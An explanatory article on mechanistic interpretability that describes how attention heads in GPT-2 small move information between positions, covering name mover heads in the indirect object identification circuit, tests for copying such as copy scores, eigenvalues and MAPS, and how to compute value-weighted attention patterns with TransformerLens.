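# Mover heads and value-weighted attention patterns in GPT-2 small

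## How an attention head moves information between token positions

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. It reads vectors at earlier positions in a text and adds a weighted mixture of them to the vector at a later position. A mover head is an attention head that copies the identity of an earlier word forward, making the model more likely to predict that word next. A value-weighted attention pattern is a table of how large a vector a head moves from each earlier position. Both concepts belong to mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to work out what a network computes from its weights and internal activity. Much of the evidence on mover heads comes from a single model, GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019.

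GPT-2 small is the smallest GPT-2 model, with 124 million parameters. According to its model card, OpenAI trained it on raw English text to predict the next token. A token is one of the 50,257 entries in GPT-2's fixed vocabulary, which includes whole words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. A first name with a space in front of it is often one token, while the same name without the space may split in two. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) give the example of "Ralph", which can split into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph.

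GPT-2 receives the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" as fourteen tokens, counting the comma. After the fourteenth, it scores every entry in its vocabulary as a possible next token. The sensible next token is "Mary", and for the model to give it a high score, information about the second token has to reach the fourteenth.

### The residual stream

Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists GPT-2 small's dimensions: 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, vectors of 768 numbers, and texts of up to 1,024 tokens. Researchers name the 144 heads by layer and head, both counted from zero, so head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

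At every token position, the model keeps a running vector of 768 numbers called the residual stream. It starts as the sum of two learned vectors, one for the token and one for its position in the text. In each layer, the attention heads read from the stream and add their outputs to it, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network, does the same. At any layer, the stream is the starting vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. What one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them subtracts it. Elhage and colleagues therefore describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own.

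After the last layer, the model normalizes the residual vector at each position, which roughly means centring it and scaling it to a standard length. It then multiplies the normalized vector by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector of 768 numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a token's unembedding vector with the normalized vector is that token's logit, its raw score as the next token. The softmax function turns the 50,257 logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

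Because the final vector is a sum, each logit is also a sum. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write it with one term for each attention head, each MLP and the starting vector. For GPT-2 small that is 144 + 12 + 1 = 157 terms, leaving aside bias constants. One can then measure how much head 9.6, for example, contributed to the logit for "Mary". The final normalization divides every term by a factor that depends on the whole vector, so the split is exact only if one treats that factor as a constant.

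### Why attention has to carry the information

An MLP acts on each position separately. It receives the vector at one position and returns a vector for the same position, without any access to its neighbours, and the normalization steps work in the same way. *Sightline* (2026) draws the consequence that attention is the only operation in such a model that moves information from one token position to another. (Some newer designs replace part of the attention with so-called state-space layers, which also move information across positions. GPT-2 has none.)

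The example sentence contains the token "to" twice, at positions 6 and 14. A place follows the first "to", and a person should follow the second. Without attention, the vector at position 14 would depend only on the token "to" and its position. The model could still learn which tokens tend to follow "to", just as it can learn that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack", but the names in this sentence would not affect its prediction. Any information about Mary at position 14 must therefore have come through one or more attention heads.

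An attention head can move information forward in the text but not backward, because a mask in each attention layer sets all weights on later positions to zero. For example, a head can carry information from "Mary" to the final "to". The position a head reads from is called the source, and the position it writes to is the destination.

### The three steps of a head

Elhage and colleagues describe a head's output in three steps. Here, x_j is the residual vector at source position j, after the normalization that GPT-2 applies at the start of each layer, and i is the destination position.

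1. The head multiplies the vector at each source by its value matrix W_V, which gives the value vector: v_j = W_V x_j.
2. It adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by an attention weight: r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j.
3. It multiplies the result by its output matrix W_O, and adds the product W_O r_i to the residual stream at position i.

In GPT-2 small, the 12 heads of a layer share the 768 dimensions equally, so a value vector has 768 / 12 = 64 numbers. Step 1 compresses each source vector from 768 numbers to 64, and step 3 expands the mixture back to 768. A head can therefore move only a 64-number extract of what the residual stream holds at a source position. Different heads can take different extracts from the same position and write them into parts of the stream where they do not interfere.

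All of the operations in steps 1 to 3 are multiplications and additions, so one can carry them out in a different order and obtain the same output:

output at i = Σ_j A_ij (W_O W_V x_j)

Most of the later analysis of heads depends on this form. The output is a sum of one vector per source position, and each vector is the attention weight multiplied by a vector that depends only on the source. McCormick (2025) remarks that W_O belongs with the value vectors, and that the mechanism is easier to understand if the attention weights are applied after W_O, although practical implementations apply them before. These implementations also join the results of all the heads in a layer into one long vector and multiply it by one large output matrix. This saves computing time, and Elhage and colleagues show that it is mathematically equivalent to having each head write to the stream independently.

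The formula above leaves out the constant bias vectors that GPT-2 adds after its multiplications. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) works through the algebra with the biases included. Because the attention weights for each destination sum to 1, the bias in the value step adds the same vector whatever the weights are. It can therefore be written as a separate constant outside the sum that isn't attributed to any particular source.

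### Where a head reads and what it writes

The attention weights A_ij come from two further matrices. The head multiplies the destination vector by W_Q to obtain a query q_i, and each source vector by W_K to obtain a key k_j. The dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of the head's dimension, is the attention score. In GPT-2 small the divisor is √64 = 8. Softmax then turns the scores for one destination into weights:

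A_ij = softmax over j of (q_i · k_j / 8), for j up to i

A head's attention pattern is the table of its weights, with a row for each destination and a column for each source. The mask leaves only the lower triangle filled, as *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) notes. Because each row sums to 1, the head always distributes its full weight, even at a destination where no earlier token is useful.

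The four matrices act only in pairs. W_Q and W_K form the QK matrix, which determines the attention weights and therefore where the head reads. W_O and W_V form the OV matrix, which determines the vector that each source contributes. Neither matrix plays a part in the other's computation, so the two can be studied separately.

This separation causes visible errors in very small models. Elhage and colleagues trained transformers with a single attention layer and found heads that help to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". At the destination "in" or "at", such a head reads from the source "keep". What it writes depends only on the source, so it raises the scores of both "mind" and "bay" in either case, which also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

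In a model of that size, multiplying a head's OV matrix by the token embeddings on one side and the unembedding on the other gives a table of how reading from any token changes the logit of any output token. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) uses this table and its QK counterpart for small models without MLPs. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, so researchers can search or summarize it but cannot read all of it.

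Describing what a head reads takes more caution in deeper models. Head 9.6 reads the residual vector at the position of "Mary", not the word itself. Layers 0 to 8 have already added to that vector, and some of what they added may have come from other positions. The token's identity is usually one part of what the vector holds.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has a two-dimensional residual stream, and a head reads from three positions and writes to the third. The residual vectors at these positions are (2, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0). The example omits normalization and biases to keep the arithmetic short. W_V turns (a, b) into (a + b, 2b), and W_O turns (a, b) into (a, a − b).

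The query at position 3 gives a source (a, b) a score of 0.69a + 1.10b, with the scaling already included. The scores are 2.48, 1.79 and 0.69. Their exponentials are close to 12, 6 and 2, which sum to 20, so the attention weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Source | x_j | Weight | v_j = W_V x_j | W_O v_j | Weight × W_O v_j |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 0.6 | (3, 2) | (3, 1) | (1.8, 0.6) |
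| 2 | (1, 1) | 0.3 | (2, 2) | (2, 0) | (0.6, 0) |
| 3 | (1, 0) | 0.1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0.1, 0.1) |

The last column sums to (2.5, 0.7), which the head writes at position 3. The three steps in their usual order give the same answer. The weighted sum of the value vectors is 0.6 × (3, 2) + 0.3 × (2, 2) + 0.1 × (1, 0) = (2.5, 1.8), and W_O turns that into (2.5, 0.7). The stream at position 3 changes from (1, 0) to (3.5, 0.7), and most of that change comes from position 1.

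### Freezing the attention pattern

The head in the example is not a linear function of its inputs, because changing a source vector changes the attention weights as well as the value vector. Suppose an earlier layer had added (1, 1) to the vector at position 1, making it (3, 2). The score for position 1 rises to about 4.28, whose exponential is about 72, and the weights become 0.9, 0.075 and 0.025. The head now writes (4.675, 0.925). The weights on positions 2 and 3 have fallen to a quarter of what they were, although their keys have not changed.

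Elhage and colleagues deal with this by imagining two runs of the model. They record every attention pattern in the first run. In the second, they can feed in any vectors, but each head must use the recorded weights. With the weights frozen at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, adding (1, 1) at position 1 changes the head's output by 0.6 × W_O W_V (1, 1) = 0.6 × (2, 0) = (1.2, 0), and the head writes (3.7, 0.7). Doubling the addition would double the change, because the head is now linear. This makes it possible to trace how each part of a source vector affects the output separately.

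In a model with only attention layers, freezing every attention pattern makes the logits a linear function of the input tokens, ignoring normalization. GPT-2 also has MLPs with a nonlinear activation function, so freezing its attention patterns does not make the whole model linear. It does make each head's output a linear function of that head's input, again with the normalization factors held fixed.

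Researchers still use frozen attention patterns, but the method's main gap is that it doesn't explain why a head attended to the tokens it did. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". With frozen patterns, the researchers could correctly trace the prediction back to the earlier "Sally", but could not explain how the heads picked out that token among all the others.

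Kamath and colleagues split the attention scores into contributions from pairs of interpretable features, one at the destination and one at the source. The heads appeared to combine a general search for names with a narrower search for the names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the feature for aunts' and uncles' names from the keys at "Sally", the model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic aunts' names instead. This analysis explains only the scores before softmax. As the worked example shows, the weight on one position also depends on the scores of all the others, and the researchers do not yet have a way to show that competition automatically.

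### The indirect object task

The sentence about Mary and John comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which sets out to explain how GPT-2 small completes it. The paper calls the task indirect object identification (IOI). The first clause names two people, the second repeats one of them as the subject who gives or says something, and the model has to supply the other, the indirect object. The task can be solved by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains.

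Four positions matter, and each has a label:

- IO is the indirect object, "Mary", at position 2.
- S1 is the first mention of the subject, "John", at position 4.
- S2 is the second mention of the subject, at position 10.
- END is the last token of the prompt, the "to" at position 14, where the model makes its prediction.

Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates. They drew names from a list of 100 English first names, and places and objects from short lists of common words. Every inserted word is a single token, so prompts from the same template line up position by position. Each template has two versions, one that names the indirect object first and one that names it second, so a model that always repeated the first name would fail on the prompts where the subject comes first.

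The main measure of success is the logit difference at END, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the subject's name. A positive value means that the model gives the correct name a higher probability. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56, and the difference was positive 99.3% of the time. On a prompt with a difference of 3.56, the model gives the correct name about 35 times the probability of the subject's name, since e^3.56 is roughly 35.

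The mean probability of the correct name was only 49%. The two figures are compatible because the probability is a share of the whole vocabulary, and a sentence that breaks off after "gave a drink to" can continue in many ways that involve neither name. The logit difference excludes those alternatives and cancels anything that raises both names equally, such as a component that only indicates that a name should come next. This is useful for studying how the model chooses between Mary and John, but a high logit difference doesn't guarantee that the model will produce either name.

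The near-perfect score also depends on the form of the prompts. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that mentions the indirect object again, such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and the clause in which John hands over some milk, so that both names occur twice. The mean logit difference fell to 1.23, and the wrong name received the higher logit in 23.4% of cases. An extra sentence about the subject left the difference at 3.64 and the error rate at 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the drop. GPT-2 small seems to rely heavily on which name has occurred twice, and much less on who is giving what to whom.

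## What makes a head a mover head

To complete the sentence about Mary and John, GPT-2 small has to move "Mary" from position 2 to position 14. Wang and colleagues found three heads that do this, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, by measuring which heads directly change the logits. They called them name mover heads because the tokens these heads copy are names.

A head has to meet three conditions on the same text to count as a mover head:

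- Attention: at the destination, the head gives a large share of its weight to a particular earlier token.
- Copying: the head's OV matrix turns the vector at that position into one that raises the logit of the same token above nearly all others.
- Direct effect: the copy changes the logits without another attention head having to read it first.

The formula for a head's output shows how the conditions fit together. With the final normalization held fixed, the head's direct contribution at destination i to the logit of a token t is

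(1/s) Σ_j A_ij (u_t · W_O W_V x_j)

where u_t is the unembedding vector of t and s is the factor by which the normalization divides. Suppose that "Mary" stands at position j. The attention condition requires a large A_ij. The copying condition requires that the dot product be larger for t = "Mary" than for nearly any other token. The direct effect condition concerns the sum as a whole. A head can also influence the answer through later heads that read its output, and the formula leaves that influence out. For a mover head, the part in the formula has to matter.

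The three name movers meet the attention condition on the IOI prompts, where they give the indirect object an average weight of 0.59. They also meet the direct effect condition, since the logit difference fell sharply when Wang and colleagues replaced a name mover's output only along paths that bypass all other heads. Copying is harder to establish, and researchers have proposed several tests for it.

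### Heads that meet only some of the conditions

Head 3.0 attends from the second "John" in the example sentence to the first. The experiments of Wang and colleagues suggest that it mainly passes on the position of the first "John", and that the name hardly matters to the heads that use its output. Someone who saw only the attention pattern might instead conclude that head 3.0 copies the name.

Head 8.11 shows that a head able to copy names does not always attend to them. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) estimated from the weights that this head would copy 88% of the names it attended to. But when they ran the model on "This is a document about" followed by a name, the name was the top token in the head's output for only 23% of the names. The OV matrix is the same in both cases, but how much the head attends to a name depends on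 the surrounding text.

A head can also affect the logits directly without copying. The head that raises "mind" and "bay" after reading "keep" has a direct effect because its model has no later attention layer, but it promotes words other than the one it read. In GPT-2 xl, the largest GPT-2 model, Elhelo and Geva counted 60 heads whose OV matrices map the names of countries to their capitals. When such a head attends to "France", it promotes "Paris", so it moves information between positions and changes the prediction without copying.

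Other heads attend to a token and pass on information about its identity without directly affecting the answer. Head 4.11, for example, attends to the previous token. At "went", it reads the first "John" and writes information about that name into the residual stream. The model isn't about to repeat "John" there, but the information lets a later head find "went" by the token that precedes it.

### The other heads in the Mary and John sentence

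Wang and colleagues explain the task using 26 heads in seven classes. The table lists the main heads in five of these classes, with the positions each reads from and writes to in the example sentence.

| Class | Heads | Destination | Source | What the head passes on | What uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" (5) | first "John" (4) | which token came before | keys of induction heads |
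| Duplicate token | 0.1, 3.0 | second "John" (10) | first "John" (4) | where the first "John" is, and that the name is a repeat | values of S-inhibition heads |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9 | second "John" (10) | "went" (5) | where the first "John" is, and that the name is a repeat | values of S-inhibition heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | last "to" (14) | second "John" (10) | the position and the identity of "John" | queries of name movers |
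| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | last "to" (14) | "Mary" (2) | the identity of "Mary" | logits |

(Three further heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, behave like weaker or less regular versions of the duplicate token and induction heads.)

Duplicate token heads at the second "John" attend to the first "John". Induction heads at the second "John" attend to "went", the token after the first. A previous token head has already marked "went" as following "John", so an induction head can match its query to that mark. Both kinds of head write a signal at position 10 that "John" is a repeat, along with a pointer to the earlier mention. S-inhibition heads carry this signal to position 14, where it enters the queries of the name movers. The name movers then give less weight to "John" and more to "Mary".

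In this sequence, only the name movers write the word the model should output. The other heads handle information about the word the model should avoid.

Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of duplicate token and induction heads with outputs from altered prompts, and the results suggest that these heads pass on a position. Prompts that changed the position signal reduced the logit difference at least 88% as much as altering the S-inhibition heads themselves. Prompts with different names in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect. If these heads had been passing on the name "John", changing the name should have had a larger effect.

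Wang and colleagues did not complete their analysis of the weights. They say they would have liked to check whether the OV matrices of duplicate token heads copy the position embeddings, the learned vectors that mark each place in the text. They also did not work out how induction heads produce a position signal. The labels are therefore based on attention patterns and the effects of replacing the heads' outputs.

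### What S-inhibition heads carry

S-inhibition heads are the easiest to confuse with mover heads. They write to the same position as the name movers and attend to a name, with an average weight of 0.51 on it, compared with 0.59 for the name movers. They also carry some information about which name it is. Someone looking only at the attention pattern could mistake them for heads that move "John" into the answer.

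Wang and colleagues used altered versions of each prompt to separate the name and position information in the S-inhibition heads' output. Replacing "John" with a random name throughout leaves the positions as they were but makes the information about the name irrelevant. Swapping the first two names, so that the sentence begins "When John and Mary", keeps "John" as the repeated name but moves the pointer to position 2, where the original sentence has "Mary". Making Mary the one who gives the drink reverses both the name and the position. In each case, the researchers inserted the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads on the altered prompt into a run on the original prompt and recomputed everything that followed.

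| Information about the name | Position as in the original | Position reversed |
|---|---|---|
| As in the original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| A random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The figures are mean logit differences. With the original position, the model gives the right name a higher logit even when the S-inhibition heads carry the wrong one. With the position reversed, it gives the wrong name a higher logit whichever name the heads carry. Wang and colleagues fitted the six values with the formula 2.31 × P + 0.99 × T, where P is 1 for the original position and −1 for the reversed one, and T is 1, 0 or −1 for the original, a random or the other name. The mean error was 7% of the baseline, so the two effects are roughly additive, and position has more than twice the effect of the name.

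The pointer seems to encode the distance between the first "John" and the second, rather than the first one's position in the text. When the researchers used S-inhibition outputs from sentences with longer openings but the same distance between the two mentions, the logit difference was 3.57, compared with 3.56 before.

S-inhibition heads bring the identity of "John" to the last position, where it makes later heads attend less to "John". A mover head that brought the same identity would make the model more likely to predict "John". The direct effect condition distinguishes mover heads from S-inhibition heads because S-inhibition heads work mainly by changing where later heads attend.

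A later result also suggests that choosing the name and supplying it are separate jobs. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) searched GPT-2 small for the smallest set of heads that meets its criterion of sufficiency on the IOI task, and found three of the four S-inhibition heads. On the paper's scale, where a sufficient set has to reach 0.9, no single head exceeds 0.073 and no pair exceeds 0.466. The set contains no name movers, plausibly because they copy whichever name they attend to, so changing the heads that direct them is enough to change the answer. This doesn't show that the name movers are dispensable, because directing attention has no effect on the output unless some head copies the name.

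### When an induction head is a mover head

Induction heads do copy tokens in other texts. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines them by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. If token A came before token B in the first copy and A has just occurred again, an induction head attends to B and makes B more likely as the next token.

Olsson and colleagues used random tokens to exclude a simpler kind of head that copies earlier tokens only because they are plausible next tokens. In ordinary text, such a head is hard to distinguish from one that uses repetition, since a word that followed "John" once may also be a sensible word to follow "John" again. In random text no token is more plausible than another, so only a head that uses the repetition can find the right one.

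Wang and colleagues ran this test on GPT-2 small with sequences of 100 random tokens, each repeated once. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five that attended most strongly to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence, and among the 20 that contributed most to the correct next token. On these sequences, both heads attend to a token, copy it and affect the logits directly, so they meet all the conditions for a mover head. In the IOI task, the same heads act at position 10 and serve as pointers.

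Calling a head a mover head on a given kind of text is therefore more accurate than calling it a mover head in general. A head can also be both an induction head and a mover head, because the first term describes how it selects its source and the second describes what it does with that source.

The boundaries of the classes can also be gradual. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) recomputed the scores for duplicate token, previous token and induction heads, using 128 sequences. Three duplicate token heads scored far above the rest. Scores for the other two classes fell off gradually, so the number of previous token or induction heads depends on the chosen cutoff. The paper also scored what it calls identity heads, which attend mainly to their own position. Such a head can change what the residual stream holds at that position, but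 it brings in nothing from other positions.

### The copy score

Wang and colleagues tested the copying condition with a measure that they call the copy score. It asks whether a head would promote a name if it gave that name its full attention. The calculation has four steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt and record the residual vector at the position of a name, after the MLP of layer 0.
2. Multiply this vector by the head's OV matrix. The result is the vector that the head would write if it gave this position a weight of 1.
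3. Apply the model's final layer normalization and then the unembedding matrix, which gives a score for each token in the vocabulary.
4. Check whether the name is among the five tokens with the highest scores.

The copy score is the share of samples that pass step 4. With 1,000 samples, all three name movers scored above 95%, and an average head scored below 20%. (Two other heads pass the same test with the sign of their OV matrix reversed.) A random ranking would place a given name in the top five about once in 10,000 attempts, so a head can score well below the name movers and still copy names far more often than chance.

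Recording the vector after layer 0 is a compromise. The vector still mainly reflects the token itself, since only one layer of attention could have added information from other positions. It has also passed through the first MLP, which seems necessary for the model to handle names properly. When Wang and colleagues knocked out that MLP, the logit difference changed sign, whereas knocking out any other single MLP had little effect on task performance.

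However, head 9.9 reads from "Mary" only after eight more layers have added to this vector. The copy score shows how the OV matrix treats an early version of the name. Only running the model can show whether the matrix treats the later version the same way.

The score also doesn't measure how large the head's output is. Step 3 rescales the vector to a standard length before producing the logits, so a head that would write a tiny vector in the right direction can score as high as one that would write a large vector. In the real model, the head's output is one of many terms in the stream and its size matters, so a head can have a high copy score and almost no influence on the prediction.

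Finally, the test uses only names, so it establishes that a head copies names but not that it copies verbs or numbers.

### The eigenvalue test

Elhage and colleagues proposed a different test in 2021, which summarizes the whole OV matrix instead of checking individual tokens. It starts from the matrix M = W_U W_O W_V W_E, where W_E is the embedding matrix and W_U is the unembedding matrix. Each column of M shows how reading one token changes the logit of every token.

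An eigenvector of M is a combination of tokens that M simply multiplies by a number, the eigenvalue. If the eigenvalue is a positive real number, reading the combination raises the logits of the same combination. For instance, an eigenvector might have positive entries for plural nouns and negative entries for singular ones. A head with a positive eigenvalue for this vector would promote plurals after reading plurals and singulars after reading singulars.

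A head's value vectors in GPT-2 small have only 64 dimensions, so M has at most 64 nonzero eigenvalues. The 64 × 64 matrix W_V W_E W_U W_O has the same nonzero eigenvalues, so one can compute them without working with the much larger M.

A random matrix usually has about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, and many complex ones. Elhage and colleagues found that most heads in their one-layer model had mainly positive eigenvalues, and concluded that 10 of the 12 heads were copying to a significant degree. This agreed with what they saw when they inspected the tables' largest entries by hand.

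They also pointed out why the test isn't proof. A matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logit of a token that the head reads. A vocabulary of two tokens is enough to show this. Take

M = [−1 −3; 2 4]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, with eigenvectors (3, −2) and (1, −1). Both eigenvalues are positive, so the head passes the test. But the first column is (−1, 2). When the head reads token 1, it lowers the logit of token 1 by 1 and raises the logit of token 2 by 2. When it reads token 2, it raises token 2 by 4 and lowers token 1 by 3. The head promotes token 2 in both cases, so it copies one of the tokens and suppresses the other.

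This can happen because the two eigenvectors point in nearly the same direction. If they were at right angles, positive eigenvalues would guarantee that every token raised its own logit. The sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of the diagonal entries, which here is −1 + 4 = 3. Positive eigenvalues therefore mean that tokens raise their own logits on average, though individual tokens can be exceptions.

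Elhage and colleagues considered some alternatives to eigenvalues. One is to look at the diagonal, whose entries show how each token affects its own logit. Another is to count how often a token raises its own logit more than any other, or how often its own logit is among the few it raises most. Including the top few allows for variants of the same word, such as one with a capital letter or without the space in front. The copy score follows the same idea. For the matrix above, counting top tokens gives 50%, which describes the head better than the eigenvalues do.

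Elhage and colleagues kept the eigenvalue test but called its evidence strong but imperfect. They also doubted that copying has a single correct definition. In somewhat larger models, they often saw heads that carry a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose pronouns and verb forms. Such a head copies some properties of a word but not the word's identity. It would not meet the definition of a mover head, although it might well have positive eigenvalues.

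The table M is also less informative for models with many layers and MLPs, because later heads do not read plain embeddings. Olsson and colleagues cited this difficulty when they defined induction heads by their behaviour instead of their weights.

### Testing every head from its parameters

Wang and colleagues used the copy score to check heads they had already found by other means. In December 2024, Elhelo and Geva used a similar calculation to search all the heads of a model. Their method, MAPS (Mapping Attention head Parameters), starts with a list of word pairs that express a relation, such as a country and its capital. For copying, the two words in each pair are the same. The method uses the weights to compute which tokens a head would promote after reading the first word, then counts how often the second word is among them.

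For GPT-2 models, the test of name copying uses 132 names. It differs from the copy score in three respects:

- It does not run the model on prompts. It takes the token's embedding, applies the first layer's MLP and the normalization before it, and uses the result as the head's input.
- The name has to be the single highest token, not one of the top five.
- A head counts as a name copier if it passes for at least 15% of the names.

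The 15% cutoff is lenient, and Elhelo and Geva checked it against random matrices with the same mean and spread as the real ones. For at least one of the relations they tested, 250 of GPT-2 xl's 1,200 trained heads passed, compared with 5 of the random matrices. A head that passes is therefore unlikely to do so by chance, but it could still fail to copy most names.

In GPT-2 small, MAPS identified all three name movers and 21 other heads that copy names. Wang and colleagues had already listed six of those 21 as backups that take over when the name movers are missing. Since 24 of the model's 144 heads passed, copying names is evidently a common ability in this model. Unlike the other 21, the name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) also attend to the right name in the IOI prompts and have a strong direct effect there.

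The earlier account does not include the remaining 15 heads. Either the estimates from the weights are wrong, or these heads can copy names but do little in the IOI task. To find out which, Elhelo and Geva ran the model on "This is a document about" followed by a name, and forced each of the 15 heads to attend only to the name. They measured how often the name was the top token in the head's output. These dynamic scores had a correlation of 0.94 with the static scores, which are estimated from the weights.

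The result supports the explanation that the heads can copy but are not much involved in IOI. It also partly answers the objection that these tests use an early version of each name, because here the heads read the vectors they receive in practice. However, the two tests that agree both measure what a head outputs when the researchers choose where it attends.

### What a head would write and where it attends

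Without forced attention, the two scores can differ considerably, as they did for head 8.11 on the prompt about a document. Elhelo and Geva then gave the model a prompt with two names, each followed by an arrow and a copy of the name, and then a third name and an arrow. The head's dynamic score rose from 0.23 to 0.92, close to its static score of 0.88.

The size of this gap varies across models, so a static score is a better guide to what a head does in some models than in others. For name copying in GPT-2 xl, the correlation between static and dynamic scores was 0.97 when the heads could attend only to the name, and 0.70 when they could attend freely. The corresponding correlations were 0.94 and 0.62 in Pythia 6.9B, and both were 0.95 in Llama-3.1 8B.

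The copy score, the eigenvalue test and MAPS are all based on weights. They examine the OV matrix, so they show what a head would write if it attended to a token. They don't show whether it does attend, which depends on the QK matrix and the text. Elhelo and Geva list the lack of QK analysis as a limitation of their method, MAPS. MAPS also leaves out the bias terms of the value and output steps.

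The static scores are still useful for predicting which heads matter when a task requires copying. When Elhelo and Geva removed the 133 heads in GPT-2 xl with the highest name-copying scores, the model's accuracy on prompts that ask it to repeat a name fell from 76% to zero. Removing the same number of other heads at random lowered it only to 65% on average. Removing the name-copying heads also lowered accuracy on a task that did not involve names, from 71% to 60%, so the effect was not entirely specific. Because so many heads were removed at once, the experiment cannot show which of them did the copying.

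Most of these tests also assume that a word is one token, as every name in the IOI prompts is. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes token copiers, heads that copy one token at a time, from concept copiers, heads that copy a whole word. For example, "windowpane" may split into "window", "p" and "ane". When the model is about to repeat the word, a token copier attends to "window" in its earlier occurrence, because that is the next token. A concept copier attends to "ane", the end of the word, where the residual stream may hold information about the whole word.

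To find the second kind, the researchers took a head's output from a prompt containing the word and inserted it into a run on a corrupted prompt. They then measured whether this raised the probability of a later token of the word, not just the first. They reasoned that a head that raises the probability of a later token probably carries the whole word. The copy score would tend to miss such a head because it measures only whether a token promotes itself.

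Researchers can also test copying in a running model by changing the head's input. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) investigates why models do worse than chance for a period during training. It applies this test to heads that promote the repeated name, which is the wrong answer in a task like IOI. Such a head could be copying the name itself or responding only to the fact that some name has occurred twice.

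The experiment substitutes another identity at the head's source position and leaves the prompt under evaluation and the name at the second mention unchanged. A head that copies would now promote the substitute, whereas one that only tracks repetition would contribute the same as before. The paper treats the result as its direct causal evidence that the heads copy. It separately checks attention and the OV matrix. For example, head 5.9 in one of its models has a score of 0.674 for copying the subject's name and attends substantially to the positions where that name occurs.

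Substituting the source has an advantage over the tests based on weights, because a head that did not attend to the source would show no change in its output. A positive result is therefore evidence of attention as well as copying, at least on the texts the researchers used.

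## How a value-weighted attention pattern is computed and read

Neither the copy score nor an attention pattern shows how much a head moves from each position in a given text. A head that attends to a position with a weight of 0.6 still moves almost nothing from it if the value vector there is close to zero.

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues therefore plotted value-weighted attention patterns, in which each entry is

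A_ij ‖v_j‖

Here A_ij is the attention weight from destination i to source j, and ‖v_j‖ is the norm, or length, of the value vector at the source. In GPT-2 small, the norm is the square root of the sum of 64 squared numbers. Attention weights are never negative, so the entry equals the length of A_ij v_j, the vector that source j adds to the head's weighted sum. It shows how large a vector the head moves from each position. (Kobayashi and colleagues had recently introduced a closely related weighting, which measures the vector after W_O.)

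In the earlier two-dimensional example, the value vectors (3, 2), (2, 2) and (1, 0) have lengths of 3.61, 2.83 and 1. Multiplying these lengths by the attention weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gives value-weighted entries of 2.16, 0.85 and 0.10. The first position has 6 times the attention weight of the third, but the vector the head moves from it is about 22 times as long.

Each row of a value-weighted pattern sums to an upper limit on the length of the head's weighted sum r_i, not to 1. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) derives this limit from the triangle inequality, by which a sum of vectors is never longer than their lengths added together. In the two-dimensional example, the row sums to 3.11 and r_i = (2.5, 1.8) has a length of 3.08. These are close because the value vectors point in similar directions. Vectors that point in different directions partly cancel, so the row sum overestimates the length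 of r_i.

### Computing the pattern for head 9.9

TransformerLens, Neel Nanda's Python library for mechanistic interpretability, can record the attention weights and value vectors of GPT-2 small during a run. The code below, which omits imports, uses the functions in the library's *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* to compute the value-weighted pattern of head 9.9.

```
model  = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2-small")
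prompt = "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
tokens = model.to_tokens(prompt)               # adds a start token

# 1. Run the prompt and store the activations
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(tokens)

# 2. Take the attention pattern and the value vectors
A = cache["pattern", 9][0, 9]                  # destination x source
V = cache["v", 9][0, :, 9]                     # source x 64
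V = V - model.b_V[9, 9]                        # remove the value bias

# 3. Compute one norm per source
norms = V.norm(dim=-1)

# 4. Multiply column j by norms[j]
weighted = A * norms[None, :]

# 5. Plot
attention_patterns(tokens=model.to_str_tokens(prompt),
                   attention=(weighted / weighted.max())[None])
```

The table has 15 rows and 15 columns because the library puts a start token in front of the 14 tokens of the sentence. Python counts from zero, so the start token is at position 0, "Mary" is at position 2 and the final "to" is at position 14. In TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, Nanda notes that OpenAI did not train GPT-2 with a start token, but that adding one often makes the model's behaviour more stable.

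In step 4, it is easy to multiply row i by norms[i] by mistake. This scales each weight by the norm of the value vector at the destination, which the head does not move. The resulting table still has zeros above the diagonal and looks plausible. One check is to divide the weighted table by the plain one. Each column of the result should contain one repeated number, except in the masked entries, where the division is zero by zero.

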